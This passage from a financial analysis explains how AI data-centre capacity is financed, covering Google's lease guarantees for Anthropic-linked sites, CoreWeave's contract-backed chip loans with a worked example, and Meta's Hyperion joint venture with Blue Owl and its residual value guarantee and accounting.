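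According to the landlords' disclosures to their shareholders, Google backed some of Fluidstack's obligations and received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. In August 2025 TeraWulf announced ten-year leases to Fluidstack at Lake Mariner worth about $6.7 billion. Google agreed to back about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received warrants that could give it about 14 per cent of TeraWulf. The following month Cipher announced its first lease to Fluidstack, worth about $3 billion over ten years. Google backed $1.4 billion of it and received warrants for about 5.4 per cent of Cipher.

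In both cases the guarantee covered slightly less than half the expected rent. The companies designed it to support the construction debt, so it mainly protects the lenders. If Fluidstack failed and nobody else wanted the building, TeraWulf's shareholders could still lose much of the income they expected.

Suppose a tenant that owes $100 million a year stops paying. Google would have to cover the guaranteed payments and, in some deals, the electricity bill. It could then take over the lease and use the building itself, or sublet it. If it found a new tenant at $70 million a year, it would lose $30 million a year for as long as the guarantee lasted. Alphabet can also end some guarantees early by making a termination payment, either after an agreed period or under specific conditions. Cash or shares from the other parties may offset part of the cost.

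Alphabet records the guarantees as a liability at their estimated fair value, which was $815 million at the end of June. That is 1.9 per cent of the maximum it could have to pay, up from 0.4 per cent in December. The estimate depends partly on inputs that can't be observed in a market, such as the likelihood that a young company will default, and it reflects Alphabet's rights under the agreements. Those rights may be worth least when Google needs them, because most of the known guarantees depend directly or indirectly on Anthropic, and if Anthropic could not pay, demand for AI capacity would probably be weak everywhere. Google would then need tenants for several sites at once, and would also lose a major cloud customer and much of the value of its stake in Anthropic.

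In return, Google gets buildings full of its own chips. Dina argues that Google uses the guarantees to compete with Nvidia in selling TPUs, and the five sites fit that explanation well. Borrowing on Google's credit lowers a developer's interest payments, which makes a TPU site cheaper to build. Google also gets the warrants and a claim on scarce buildings with power already connected. It does not get to run the sites, and Alphabet leaves the developers' companies out of its consolidated accounts because it does not direct the activities that matter most to their economic performance. Google's main power over the buildings begins when a tenant defaults.

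Reports differ on how far Google's support extends beyond rent. 智通财经 describes lease guarantees that helped Anthropic obtain about $35 billion of financing. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, cites a Bloomberg report of a $35 billion loan, backed by Google, for leasing the chips at five data centres. Guaranteeing payments on the chips as well as the buildings would be much riskier for Google, because chips lose value faster.

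In more recent deals Anthropic is the direct tenant. In July 2026 it signed a 20-year lease with TeraWulf for a site at Hawesville, Kentucky, with about 401 megawatts for computing equipment, the first of it due in the second half of 2027. TeraWulf expects about $19 billion over the lease, or an average of $950 million a year, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026). TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said Google's credit support for the lease had improved the company's borrowing terms, but by early November TeraWulf had not disclosed the size of the loan or the interest rate.

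The Kentucky lease is also longer than the guarantees Alphabet had reported by September, which had at most 15 years left to run. If Google's support there follows the same pattern, TeraWulf will depend on Anthropic's credit alone for the last five years. A similar arrangement may soon cover sites owned by Nexus Data Centers, a private Texas developer. MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) reported that banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to lend Nexus $15 billion, with Google guaranteeing Anthropic's lease payments.

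Google owns a minority stake in Crux AI, a compute venture between Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone, and has promised $10 billion of backstops for it. Google is also a supplier to Crux under a $16.8 billion contract, which Alphabet counts in its revenue backlog. Some of the revenue Google expects from Crux may therefore depend on borrowing that Google's own guarantees made possible.

### Spending, leases and debt

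Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Most of it went on data centres, servers and chips. Its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash that quarter, about $9.1 billion less than it spent on property and equipment. It issued $28.7 billion of notes, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and did not buy back any shares. *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Alphabet still expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and more than $300 billion in 2027.

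These figures leave out most of what Alphabet has promised to pay later. The table compares its commitments at the end of June and September.

| Alphabet's commitments | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments, mainly long-term supply agreements | $707.0 billion | $924.4 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet started | $85.2 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Backstops signed for other companies' data centres | $43.8 billion | $48.0 billion |
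| Guarantees mainly for power equipment | $7.6 billion | $22.8 billion |
| Long-term debt | $98.2 billion | $125.1 billion |

The rows measure different kinds of obligation, so they should not be added together. Alphabet must pay for the chips and components it has ordered under fixed commitments, and rent once its leases begin. It pays under the backstops only if another party defaults. The leases, mostly for data centres and energy infrastructure, start between 2026 and 2031 and run for up to 26 years.

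Their total grew by more than half in three months, so even Google, which has the largest fleet of its own, now depends heavily on other companies' buildings. Google also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, an AI competitor. Leasing a building does not weaken Google's control over the chips it installs there, but SpaceX runs the machines it rents to Google.

Amazon and Microsoft are spending on a similar scale to Alphabet. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Microsoft reported $37.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025, including assets acquired through finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. About two-thirds of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly AI chips and other processors. It has to earn that money back within a few years, which gives it a reason to sign long customer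 contracts even though they limit its freedom to reassign the chips.

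## CoreWeave and other neoclouds: rented capacity built on borrowed money

CoreWeave earns its revenue by renting out chips, and it borrows most of what they cost. It has no business like a search engine or online shop to pay for them. The company started in 2017, opened its cloud service in 2020 and sold shares to the public in March 2025. By the end of September 2026, customers had promised it about $132.5 billion in future payments. It owed lenders $46.9 billion, nearly twice as much as six months earlier.

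The first-quarter figures below come from CoreWeave's quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

| CoreWeave | First quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
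|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.08 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$0.14 billion | +$0.21 billion |
| Net interest | $0.54 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Net loss | $0.74 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | $98.8 billion | about $132.5 billion |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $24.9 billion | $46.9 billion |

CoreWeave made an operating profit in the third quarter, but its interest expense was four times as large. Its operations brought in about $2 billion of cash, and it spent $9.4 billion on equipment. CoreWeave earns revenue from its backlog only as it gets machines running, and it had about 1.7 gigawatts of active power out of more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract. (The September backlog uses a slightly broader definition.)

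### How a customer's contract becomes a loan

A neocloud usually needs a customer before it can borrow. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*, lenders want either a signed contract for the capacity or a backstop from a hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating, meaning that rating agencies consider default unlikely. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, known as DDTL 4.0, is a "delayed draw term loan", which a borrower takes in stages as it buys equipment.

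The customer was Meta, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, from the investment newsletter tscsw. CoreWeave set up a special-purpose vehicle, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, to hold the contract and borrow the money. The vehicle can draw on the loan until the end of June 2027, and the amount depends on the price of the equipment and on how comfortably the expected income covers the loan payments.

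The vehicle then buys the chips and installs them in a data centre, usually one that CoreWeave leases. According to The Energy Mag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026), the lenders require each chip to sit at an approved site and belong to a specific deployment, and they must have a contractual right to enter the building. Lenders to bitcoin miners often had looser terms and sometimes struggled to find their collateral when a miner got into trouble.

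Once the machines are running, the customer's payments go into accounts that pay out in a fixed order. Power and other operating costs come first, then interest and principal. The vehicle must also keep about three months of these payments in reserve. CoreWeave gets what remains. Monthly repayments of principal start by mid-2027, or earlier for a data centre that misses its delivery deadline, and the loan ends in March 2032. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood says most of CoreWeave's debt works similarly, with each loan repaid by the time the customer's contract ends.

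Moody's rated DDTL 4.0 A3, which made it the first investment-grade loan secured on AI chips, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the loan. The rating depends heavily on Meta's credit. CoreWeave's effective interest rate on this loan was 7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent on its oldest chip-backed loan.

DDTL 4.0 is also non-recourse, so if its special-purpose vehicle can't pay, lenders can take the vehicle's assets but generally cannot pursue CoreWeave for the rest. This is unusual for CoreWeave, since about $41.6 billion of its $46.9 billion debt gives lenders a claim on the company itself. A special-purpose vehicle makes clear which lender has a claim on which chips and contracts, but for most of this debt it does not protect CoreWeave if a project fails.

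### A worked example

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips, servers and network equipment for one customer, which signs a five-year take-or-pay contract. The figures here are invented but roughly realistic. Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* gives a range of 25 to 30 per cent for unrated borrowers' down payments, and CoreWeave's debt costs it an average of 7.9 per cent a year.

| Item | Amount |
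|---|---|
| Equipment | $1,000 million |
| Neocloud's own money | $250 million |
| Five-year loan at 8% | $750 million |
| Customer's payments | $350 million a year |
| Power, rent and staff | $100 million a year |
| Loan payments | $188 million a year |
| Left for the neocloud | $62 million a year |
| Resale value of the equipment after five years | $200 million |

The neocloud repays the loan in five equal annual payments of about $188 million, calculated as 750 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁵). After five years it has received $310 million for the $250 million it put in. It also owns the equipment, so most of its profit depends on what old chips are worth.

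Because the contract is take-or-pay, the customer in this example leaves only if it goes bankrupt or if the neocloud breaks the contract in a way that lets the customer terminate. After two years, the neocloud still owes $484 million.

| What happens | Lenders | Neocloud, before tax and head-office costs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer stays, equipment then sells for $200 million | Repaid in full | Gains $260 million |
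| Customer stays, equipment is then worthless | Repaid in full | Gains $60 million |
| Customer leaves after two years, a new one pays $300 million a year | Repaid in full | Loses $90 million unless the equipment has resale value |
| Customer leaves after two years, a new one pays $245 million a year | $43 million short every year | Gets nothing more, and must cover the shortfall if the loan has recourse |
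| Customer leaves after two years, lenders sell the equipment for $400 million | $84 million short | Loses $126 million, plus the shortfall if the loan has recourse |

A replacement customer has to pay at least $288 million a year to cover the running costs and the loan, so rental prices can fall by about 18 per cent before the lenders have a problem. The lenders lose nothing from a fall in chip prices while the original customer keeps paying. The danger is that the customer stops paying and chip prices fall at the same time, as would probably happen in a slump in demand for AI.

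In 2026, however, prices rose. CoreWeave's managers said its older Ampere and Hopper chips rented for 30 to 50 per cent more in the third quarter than in the second. This is good evidence against the view that AI chips lose their earning power within two or three years. It is weaker evidence about what they will earn in 2030. Global Data Center Hub points out that part of the increase is due to a shortage that will end when supply catches up.

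### Cheaper loans, then riskier ones

Chip-backed loans became much cheaper as lenders got used to them. Wing VC estimates that CoreWeave paid about 8.7 percentage points above the benchmark dollar rate in 2023, and 2.25 points above it on its DDTL 4.0 loan. A small neocloud without an investment-grade customer is still quoted 8 to 9 points above the benchmark, and it has to compete with CoreWeave for the same customers.

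CoreWeave's next loans were riskier for lenders. DDTL 5.0 depends on two unnamed customers without investment-grade ratings, and the loan itself is rated below investment grade, at Ba2 and BB+. In *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, Dave Friedman infers that the customers are frontier AI labs, which have promised enormous sums but have a short record of paying bills on this scale.

In August CoreWeave arranged DDTL 5.5, a $2.6 billion loan facility that runs for about five years. Unlike in CoreWeave's earlier facilities, the customer contracts do not last as long as the debt, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). If the contract in the worked example lasted three years instead of five, $335 million of debt would remain when it expired. The lenders would then depend on a renewal, a new customer or the value of three-year-old chips.

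Investors became more nervous in the autumn. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40 per cent in a month, and yields on some of its bonds rose above 16 per cent (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said it would not issue more unsecured debt at those yields and would borrow against sets of contracts instead. One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

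The gap between 7 per cent on DDTL 4.0 and 16 per cent on the bonds is partly due to the market worsening in between. But it also suggests that investors have much more trust in Meta's promise to pay than in CoreWeave's.

### How much power the customers have

CoreWeave got 65 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from two customers, which it does not name in its filing. One provided 45 per cent and the other 20 per cent. The larger is probably Microsoft, which provided about 67 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to the newsletter longyield. OpenAI and Meta should account for more of its revenue in future. Meta committed about $21 billion in a single order in March 2026.

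These customers own none of CoreWeave's chips but have considerable influence over them. Their contracts require Nvidia hardware, so CoreWeave can't fill their orders with something cheaper. They also influence when CoreWeave gets its money. The DDTL 4.0 agreement contains a cash trap, which stops the vehicle from passing money to CoreWeave after a breach serious enough to let the customer terminate, even if the customer doesn't terminate and no loan payment is missed. A serious dispute with Meta could therefore cut off CoreWeave's share of the income while Meta was still using the machines and paying for them.

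Customers are also becoming lenders, in effect, by paying CoreWeave in advance. In the third quarter its deferred revenue, money received for services it has yet to provide, rose by $2.1 billion, more than all the cash its operations generated. Chief executive Michael Intrator expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 is to come from customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia. Prepayment is probably cheaper than borrowing, unless CoreWeave has to offer too large a discount to get it. A customer that has paid in advance also has more to lose if CoreWeave fails, so it has a stronger reason to help the company through a difficult year.

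The customers' strongest leverage is the option not to renew. All the revenue under contract in March was due within seven years, most of it within four. CoreWeave's operating leases had an average of 11 years left, and it had committed to roughly $60 billion of rent on leases that had not yet begun, some of which run for 16 years. CoreWeave would still owe this rent if Microsoft or Meta moved its work into its own buildings.

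CoreWeave has tried to reduce this exposure by owning more of the property. In 2025 it offered about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, one of its landlords, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal. CoreWeave also holds 20 per cent of a joint venture, formed in June 2025, that is building a campus in Kenilworth, New Jersey, and in early 2026 it committed up to $1.2 billion to two other joint ventures. Owning a share of a building gives CoreWeave some of the landlord's profit but does not ensure that the building has a tenant.

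For now, the chip shortage gives CoreWeave a strong position. On its August 2026 earnings call, Agrawal said that several customers were competing for each chip the company brought online, and that it favoured strategically important deals, new customers and good returns when allocating capacity. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25 per cent in July and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter. A customer that left in 2026 would have had trouble finding the same capacity elsewhere. Large customers therefore have the most power over CoreWeave when contracts come up for renewal in a weak market, and they had much less in late 2026.

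### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and buyer of last resort

CoreWeave depends on Nvidia even more than on any customer. Its customers have specified Nvidia chips, and it has no long-term contract with Nvidia that guarantees supply or payment terms. Nvidia could raise prices or favour another buyer after filling existing orders.

Nvidia also invests in CoreWeave. In January 2026 it bought about 23 million shares for $2 billion, adding to an earlier stake. The purchase was about 4 per cent of the company but carried less than 2 per cent of the votes, because CoreWeave's Class B shares have ten votes each. The co-founders can obtain these in exchange for some of their ordinary shares. By the share counts in CoreWeave's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), Class B shares make up a fifth of all shares and over 70 per cent of the votes. Nvidia's influence therefore comes from supplying chips,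 and hardly at all from its shareholding.

Under a September 2025 agreement that runs until April 2032, Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to others, up to an initial value of $6.3 billion. The agreement costs Nvidia little while CoreWeave is sold out. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* argues that it makes CoreWeave's expansion easier to finance and hard for rivals to match. In the worked example, such an agreement would make Nvidia the replacement customer. But the sum is less than 5 per cent of CoreWeave's backlog, so it could cover a few empty data centres but not the loss of Microsoft or Meta.

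Critics call these arrangements circular, because Nvidia gives money to a company that spends it on Nvidia's chips. *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating*, an investor's commentary by abhcm, treats this circularity as the defining development of 2026. Nvidia's $2 billion covers about 5 per cent of the $37 billion to $39 billion that CoreWeave plans in capital spending that year. But CoreWeave also borrows, and with a 25 per cent down payment, $2 billion supports $8 billion of purchases, or about a fifth of the year's spending. That is enough to affect Nvidia's sales, though customers' contracts still support far more of CoreWeave's borrowing than Nvidia does.

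Other companies besides Nvidia have more than one role in CoreWeave's business. CoreWeave issued $350 million of its shares to OpenAI as part of their March 2025 contract. Jane Street, a trading firm that trains models on CoreWeave's machines, invested $1 billion in CoreWeave in 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026).

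Nvidia's support for neoclouds has probably increased competition among companies that rent out chips, and it has strengthened Nvidia's own position among those that make them. The support gives developers that want to avoid Google and Amazon more companies to rent from. Without Nvidia's money and guarantees, CoreWeave would have grown more slowly and paid more for its debt. But Nvidia can also decide which neoclouds grow, and the companies it supports are unlikely to switch to a competitor's chips.

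### Other neoclouds and new entrants

Microsoft spread its purchases well beyond CoreWeave in the autumn of 2025, when it was short of capacity.

| Supplier | Announced | What Microsoft agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | September 2025 | $17.4 billion of capacity through 2031, with an option to raise it to $19.4 billion |
| Nscale | October 2025 | About 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at sites in Europe and the United States |
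| IREN | November 2025 | $9.7 billion of capacity over five years in Childress, Texas |
| Lambda | November 2025 | Tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, in a deal worth several billion dollars |

The Nscale order alone comes to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, at about 2.5 per chip, which is nearly as much as xAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Deals like these let Microsoft use much more compute than its ownership share suggests. They also leave the suppliers with the risk that the chips will be worth little in five years.

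Unlike CoreWeave, IREN, a former bitcoin miner, owns its Texas site and grid connection as well as its chips. Its contract with Microsoft has similar proportions to the worked example, with $9.7 billion of revenue against $5.8 billion of equipment. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20 per cent of the contract, enough to cover about a third of the equipment cost. If Microsoft leaves after five years, IREN will be left with old chips but will owe no rent on the site.

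SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, plans to enter the American market with far more capital than most neoclouds have. It announced its neocloud business, SB Neo, in July 2026 and expects it to start operating in 2027. SoftBank Corp., the group's telecoms company, will own 51 per cent and the parent, SoftBank Group, 49 per cent. *SoftBank unveils plans to enter the US neocloud business with SB Neo* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Japan Times report that the business aims to supply around 10 gigawatts by 2030. CoreWeave, which has years of experience and 1.7 gigawatts running, is aiming for at least 8 gigawatts by the same date. SB Neo's experience so far is a trial service that SoftBank Corp. has run in Japan since April.

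The consultancy McKinsey has warned that most neoclouds are fragile because they rent out similar hardware and have few ways to stand out. Another seller with 10 gigawatts would make them more fragile. SB Neo could probably survive a price war longer than an independent neocloud if its parents were willing to cover its losses. abhcm expects the first breach of loan terms to come from the most exposed companies, which are those with expensive loans and weak customers.

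Meta plans to sell compute too, although it also rents from CoreWeave and Nebius. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October 2025 that other companies kept asking to buy compute from Meta, and that selling it would be an option if Meta built too much. Meta can charge less for spare capacity than a neocloud, because its advertising business pays for the chips whether or not Meta rents them out. Meta would also have the most to sell when its own demand was weak, which is when CoreWeave would be trying to persuade it to renew its contract.

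## Meta's Hyperion: a joint venture that owns the campus its tenant runs

Meta will rent the buildings at Hyperion, a campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, from a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80 per cent of the venture and Meta holds 20 per cent. Meta will supply the machines and run the site itself, whereas under its contracts with CoreWeave and Nebius it uses machines that other companies own and run.

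Meta (2025) announced the venture on 21 October 2025, when construction was well under way. It estimated the cost of the campus at about $27 billion, which the partners agreed to pay in proportion to their stakes. Blue Owl's share is therefore about $21.6 billion and Meta's about $5.4 billion.

Meta contributed the land and the partly finished buildings, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, apparently to reduce Meta's stake to 20 per cent. If $7 billion bought 80 per cent, the whole venture was worth $8.75 billion at the start and Meta's 20 per cent was worth $1.75 billion. Meta's land and buildings would then have been worth about $4.75 billion, the sum of its stake and the payment. This is consistent with Meta's accounts, in which it valued its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025.

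### Who borrowed the money

Blue Owl's side borrowed most of the money it is contributing. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor LLC sold $27.3 billion of bonds in October 2025. Sources disagree about what Beignet is. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), a commentary in a capital-markets magazine, and several blogs describe it as the joint venture itself.

The rating agency's description points to a different answer. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, Beignet issued the debt "to finance its partnership with Meta". That makes Beignet one of the partners. Meta's announcement fits this reading, since it describes the debt as a source of Blue Owl's capital, and CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision* also attributes the bonds to Blue Owl's side. The chain of companies therefore looks like this:

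| Company | Role | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Beignet Investor LLC | Owes the $27.3 billion and holds Blue Owl's side of the venture | Funds managed by Blue Owl |
| The joint venture | Develops and owns the campus | Blue Owl's side 80%, Meta 20% |
| Laidley | Holds the site for the venture | The joint venture |
| Meta | Builds and manages the campus, and rents all of it | Meta's shareholders |

The Laidley row is the least certain. Its source, findvalue23 in the investment newsletter *Study*, places Laidley directly under Beignet because it treats Beignet as the joint venture itself.

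Beignet borrowed $5.7 billion more than Blue Owl's share of the construction cost. Most of the difference probably goes on interest, because the bonds cost about $1.8 billion a year and Meta's rent does not start until 2029. Blue Owl's side also raised some equity, about $2.5 billion according to invest24, a set of investor's notes, or about $3 billion according to AI CERTs, a training company. On either figure, because bond investors are paying for most of the campus, Blue Owl's side has put in less of its own money for 80 per cent of the venture than the $5.4 billion Meta owes for its 20 per cent.

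The bonds pay 6.58 per cent and fall due in May 2049. (CreditSights gives 6.681 per cent, probably a slip.) S&P rated them A+, one level below Meta's own rating, and no other large agency rated them. Meta named the bond manager PIMCO as a buyer, and funds run by BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to AI CERTs.

Investors thought the bonds were cheap. Their price rose by about 10 per cent when trading began, giving buyers a paper gain of roughly $2.7 billion. Meta could have borrowed for less, since its own bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44 per cent. findvalue23 puts the extra cost at about $6.5 billion, but this assumes the whole debt stays outstanding until 2049, whereas AI CERTs reports that Beignet will repay it gradually. With equal annual payments from 2029, the extra cost would be nearer $5 billion, and Meta would bear most of it through its rent.

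### Who owns the chips

The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connectivity. Meta's announcement does not mention servers, and the sum is about right for a campus without them. S&P gives Hyperion's capacity as 2.064 gigawatts, so the cost is $13.1 million per megawatt. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a 200-megawatt campus, everything except computing equipment costs $13 million per megawatt.

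On his figures, the machines to fill Hyperion would cost another $58 billion, about twice as much as the campus. Meta will presumably buy most of them, as it does for the data centres it owns, though it could lease some from another investor. Either way, the venture has no claim on the machines, so Blue Owl's investors avoid the risk that the chips will lose value quickly.

### A twenty-year lease in four-year pieces

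Meta has agreed to rent the whole campus from 2029. Each lease runs for four years, and Meta can extend it to a total of 20 years. According to findvalue23, the first term starts on 1 June 2029, so the fifth would end in the month the bonds fall due.

So far Meta has committed to only the first lease period, at a total rent of about $12.3 billion, less than half the cost of the campus. The short term suits Meta because it replaces its chips every few years and can decide whether it still wants a building around the time it would have to refill it. The short term also keeps Meta's reported obligation small, because under accounting rules a tenant counts an extension only if it is reasonably certain to use it.

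The lenders need Meta, or somebody else, to pay rent for much longer than four years. Meta's rent averages about $3.1 billion a year, and Blue Owl's 80 per cent share is about $2.5 billion before the venture's expenses. Repaying $27.3 billion over 20 years at 6.58 per cent, in equal annual payments, would also take about $2.5 billion a year. The actual repayment schedule may differ, but on these numbers repaying the bonds would take nearly all of Blue Owl's share of the rent. Blue Owl's own investors would have to profit from higher rents later or from the campus's value in 2049.

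Meta also carries much of the construction risk. findvalue23 reports that Meta pays any costs above 105 per cent of the budget, so the venture absorbs only about the first $1.35 billion of any overrun. If the buildings are late, Meta still owes the full rent and gets the money back gradually as credits.

### The residual value guarantee

A lender would not normally put up $27 billion against a four-year lease. Meta solved this problem by promising to compensate the venture if it leaves and the campus has lost too much value. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that this guarantee was what set off a bidding war among lenders. (Nvidia has made a similar promise for a site in Ohio.)

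The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. Meta can leave at the end of years 4, 8, 12 and 16, so it covers every exit before the leases run out. If Meta ends or declines to renew a lease, and certain other conditions apply, it owes:

Payment = min(cap, max(0, guaranteed value − market value))

The inner part of the formula gives the shortfall, or zero if the property is worth more than Meta guaranteed. The outer part limits the payment to the cap. Meta's quarterly report for March 2026 describes the maximum payment as the whole shortfall and does not mention a lower cap. Since the property can't be worth less than zero, the shortfall can't exceed the guaranteed value, which may itself be the cap.

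The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. The starting value is slightly more than the $27.3 billion of bonds, which suggests that Meta and Blue Owl set it to protect the lenders.

The cases below use invented values to show how the guarantee would work in 2037, after eight years. They treat the campus as one property with a guaranteed value and cap of $22 billion.

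| Illustrative case | Market value | Guarantee payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta renews | Does not matter | None | Meta pays rent for four more years, about $12.3 billion if the rent has not changed |
| Meta leaves, high value | $25 billion | max(0, 22 − 25) = 0 | The venture has an empty campus worth more than the guaranteed value |
| Meta leaves, low value | $12 billion | max(0, 22 − 12) = $10 billion | The venture has $10 billion in cash and a campus worth $12 billion |

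If a separate cap limited Meta's payment to $8 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion of the $10 billion shortfall in the last case, and the venture would bear the other $2 billion.

In the last case, Meta avoids $12.3 billion of rent by leaving but has to pay $10 billion immediately. It saves only $2.3 billion over the four years and gives up two gigawatts of data centre space. If it renews, it could still owe a guarantee payment at the next exit, but the guaranteed value would be lower by then. So when the campus is worth little, Meta has a strong reason to stay even if it needs the space only modestly. Leaving costs Meta little when other companies want the campus, but Meta is also most likely to want the campus then.

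The guarantee applies to each property separately, so Meta may be able to give up one building and keep the rest. It would then owe the shortfall only on that building.

### Why the venture is missing from Meta's balance sheet

If a company controls another business, accounting rules generally require it to consolidate that business, which means adding all of its assets and debts to its own accounts. Usually the majority owner does this. Hyperion's owner is a "variable interest entity", a type of company in which ownership stakes are a poor guide to who is in control. Under American rules, a company has to consolidate such an entity if it meets two conditions:

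1. It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
2. It must absorb losses, or has a right to benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Meta clearly meets the second condition. In March 2026 it put its maximum loss from the venture at $45.99 billion. That figure consists of its stake, the money it still has to contribute, the first four years' rent and the full $28 billion guarantee. It has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable.

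The question therefore depends on power over the venture. Although Meta builds, manages and fully occupies the campus, it concluded that remarketing, meaning negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, affects the venture's performance most. Meta does not direct those decisions, so it leaves the venture out of its accounts and reports only the value of its own stake.

There is a reasonable argument for this. While Meta remains the tenant, the venture collects an agreed rent that depends little on how well the property is managed. Meta's promise to cover large overruns also limits how much its construction decisions can cost the venture. The venture's results vary most if Meta leaves, when they depend on how well someone re-lets or sells the campus.

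The guarantee weakens that argument. If the venture gets a poor price for a building in the first 16 years, Meta makes up the shortfall, so bad remarketing could hurt Meta more than the venture. Meta also decides whether any remarketing happens, because it chooses whether to renew. That choice probably matters more to the venture than anything Blue Owl is likely to do before 2045. Meta says it included expected guarantee payments in its analysis, but it has not published the calculation.

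Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion and gave the accounts a clean opinion. It also listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label American auditors must attach to important items that required especially difficult judgement. IFR quotes EY as finding the audit of this decision "especially challenging" and reads the label as a sign of a borderline case, though the label doesn't mean that EY thought Meta was wrong. Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated* (2026) called the label a rare warning.

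IFR asks how the debt can be off the balance sheet when Meta bears so much of the risk, though its bigger complaint is that the deal has drawn scrutiny Meta did not need. It also cites a February 2026 opinion from the rating agency Moody's that mentioned the Hyperion deal and criticised "limitations" in hyperscalers' disclosure of their liabilities. The points about risk and disclosure are fair, but the accounting test requires power as well as exposure to risk. Investors who want to know how much Meta could lose can find the figure, $46 billion, in the notes to its accounts rather than on the balance sheet.

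Consolidating the venture might also change less than critics expect. If Beignet borrows for Blue Owl and is not the venture itself, its bonds are not the venture's debt. Meta could then add the venture to its accounts, show the campus as an asset and record Blue Owl's 80 per cent as an outside interest, without necessarily adding the $27.3 billion in bonds to its own borrowings. It would probably have to include the bonds only if it concluded that it controlled Beignet too.

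IFR predicted that the deal might not become a template, because another auditor could reach a different conclusion. Five months later Meta repeated it. Meta (2026) announced a venture with BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, and the terms are very similar:

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's stake | Blue Owl, 80% | BlackRock, 80% |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
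| Investor's debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Initial guaranteed value | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
| Leases | Four years, extendable to 20 | Four years, extendable to 20 |
| First capacity or rent | 2029 | 2028 |

At El Paso, too, the guarantee starts slightly above the debt but below the cost of the campus. This is good evidence that the guarantee mainly protects the lenders.

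### From $35 billion of future leases to $356 billion

Hyperion is a small part of what Meta has agreed to rent. The total for leases that Meta has signed but that have not yet begun has grown tenfold in 18 months, and it appears only in a note to Meta's accounts. The 2025 figures below come from OpenCapital, a financial data site, and Particle News, which summarised a Bloomberg analysis. The 2026 figures come from Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* and 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026).

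| Date | Meta's leases signed but not yet started |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | $35.3 billion |
| 30 September 2025 | $58.1 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $104 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $182.9 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $279.0 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $355.7 billion |

The widely reported $279 billion is the June figure. Meta signed about $68 billion of further data centre leases in July, and some readers added the two to get $347 billion. BTW Media warned against this because the figures have different dates. By September, the reported total had passed $347 billion.

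Alphabet's total on the same date was a little over a third of Meta's. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the combined total for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion. Meta therefore accounts for more than a quarter of that, although it is the only one of the five without an established cloud business to help pay the rent.

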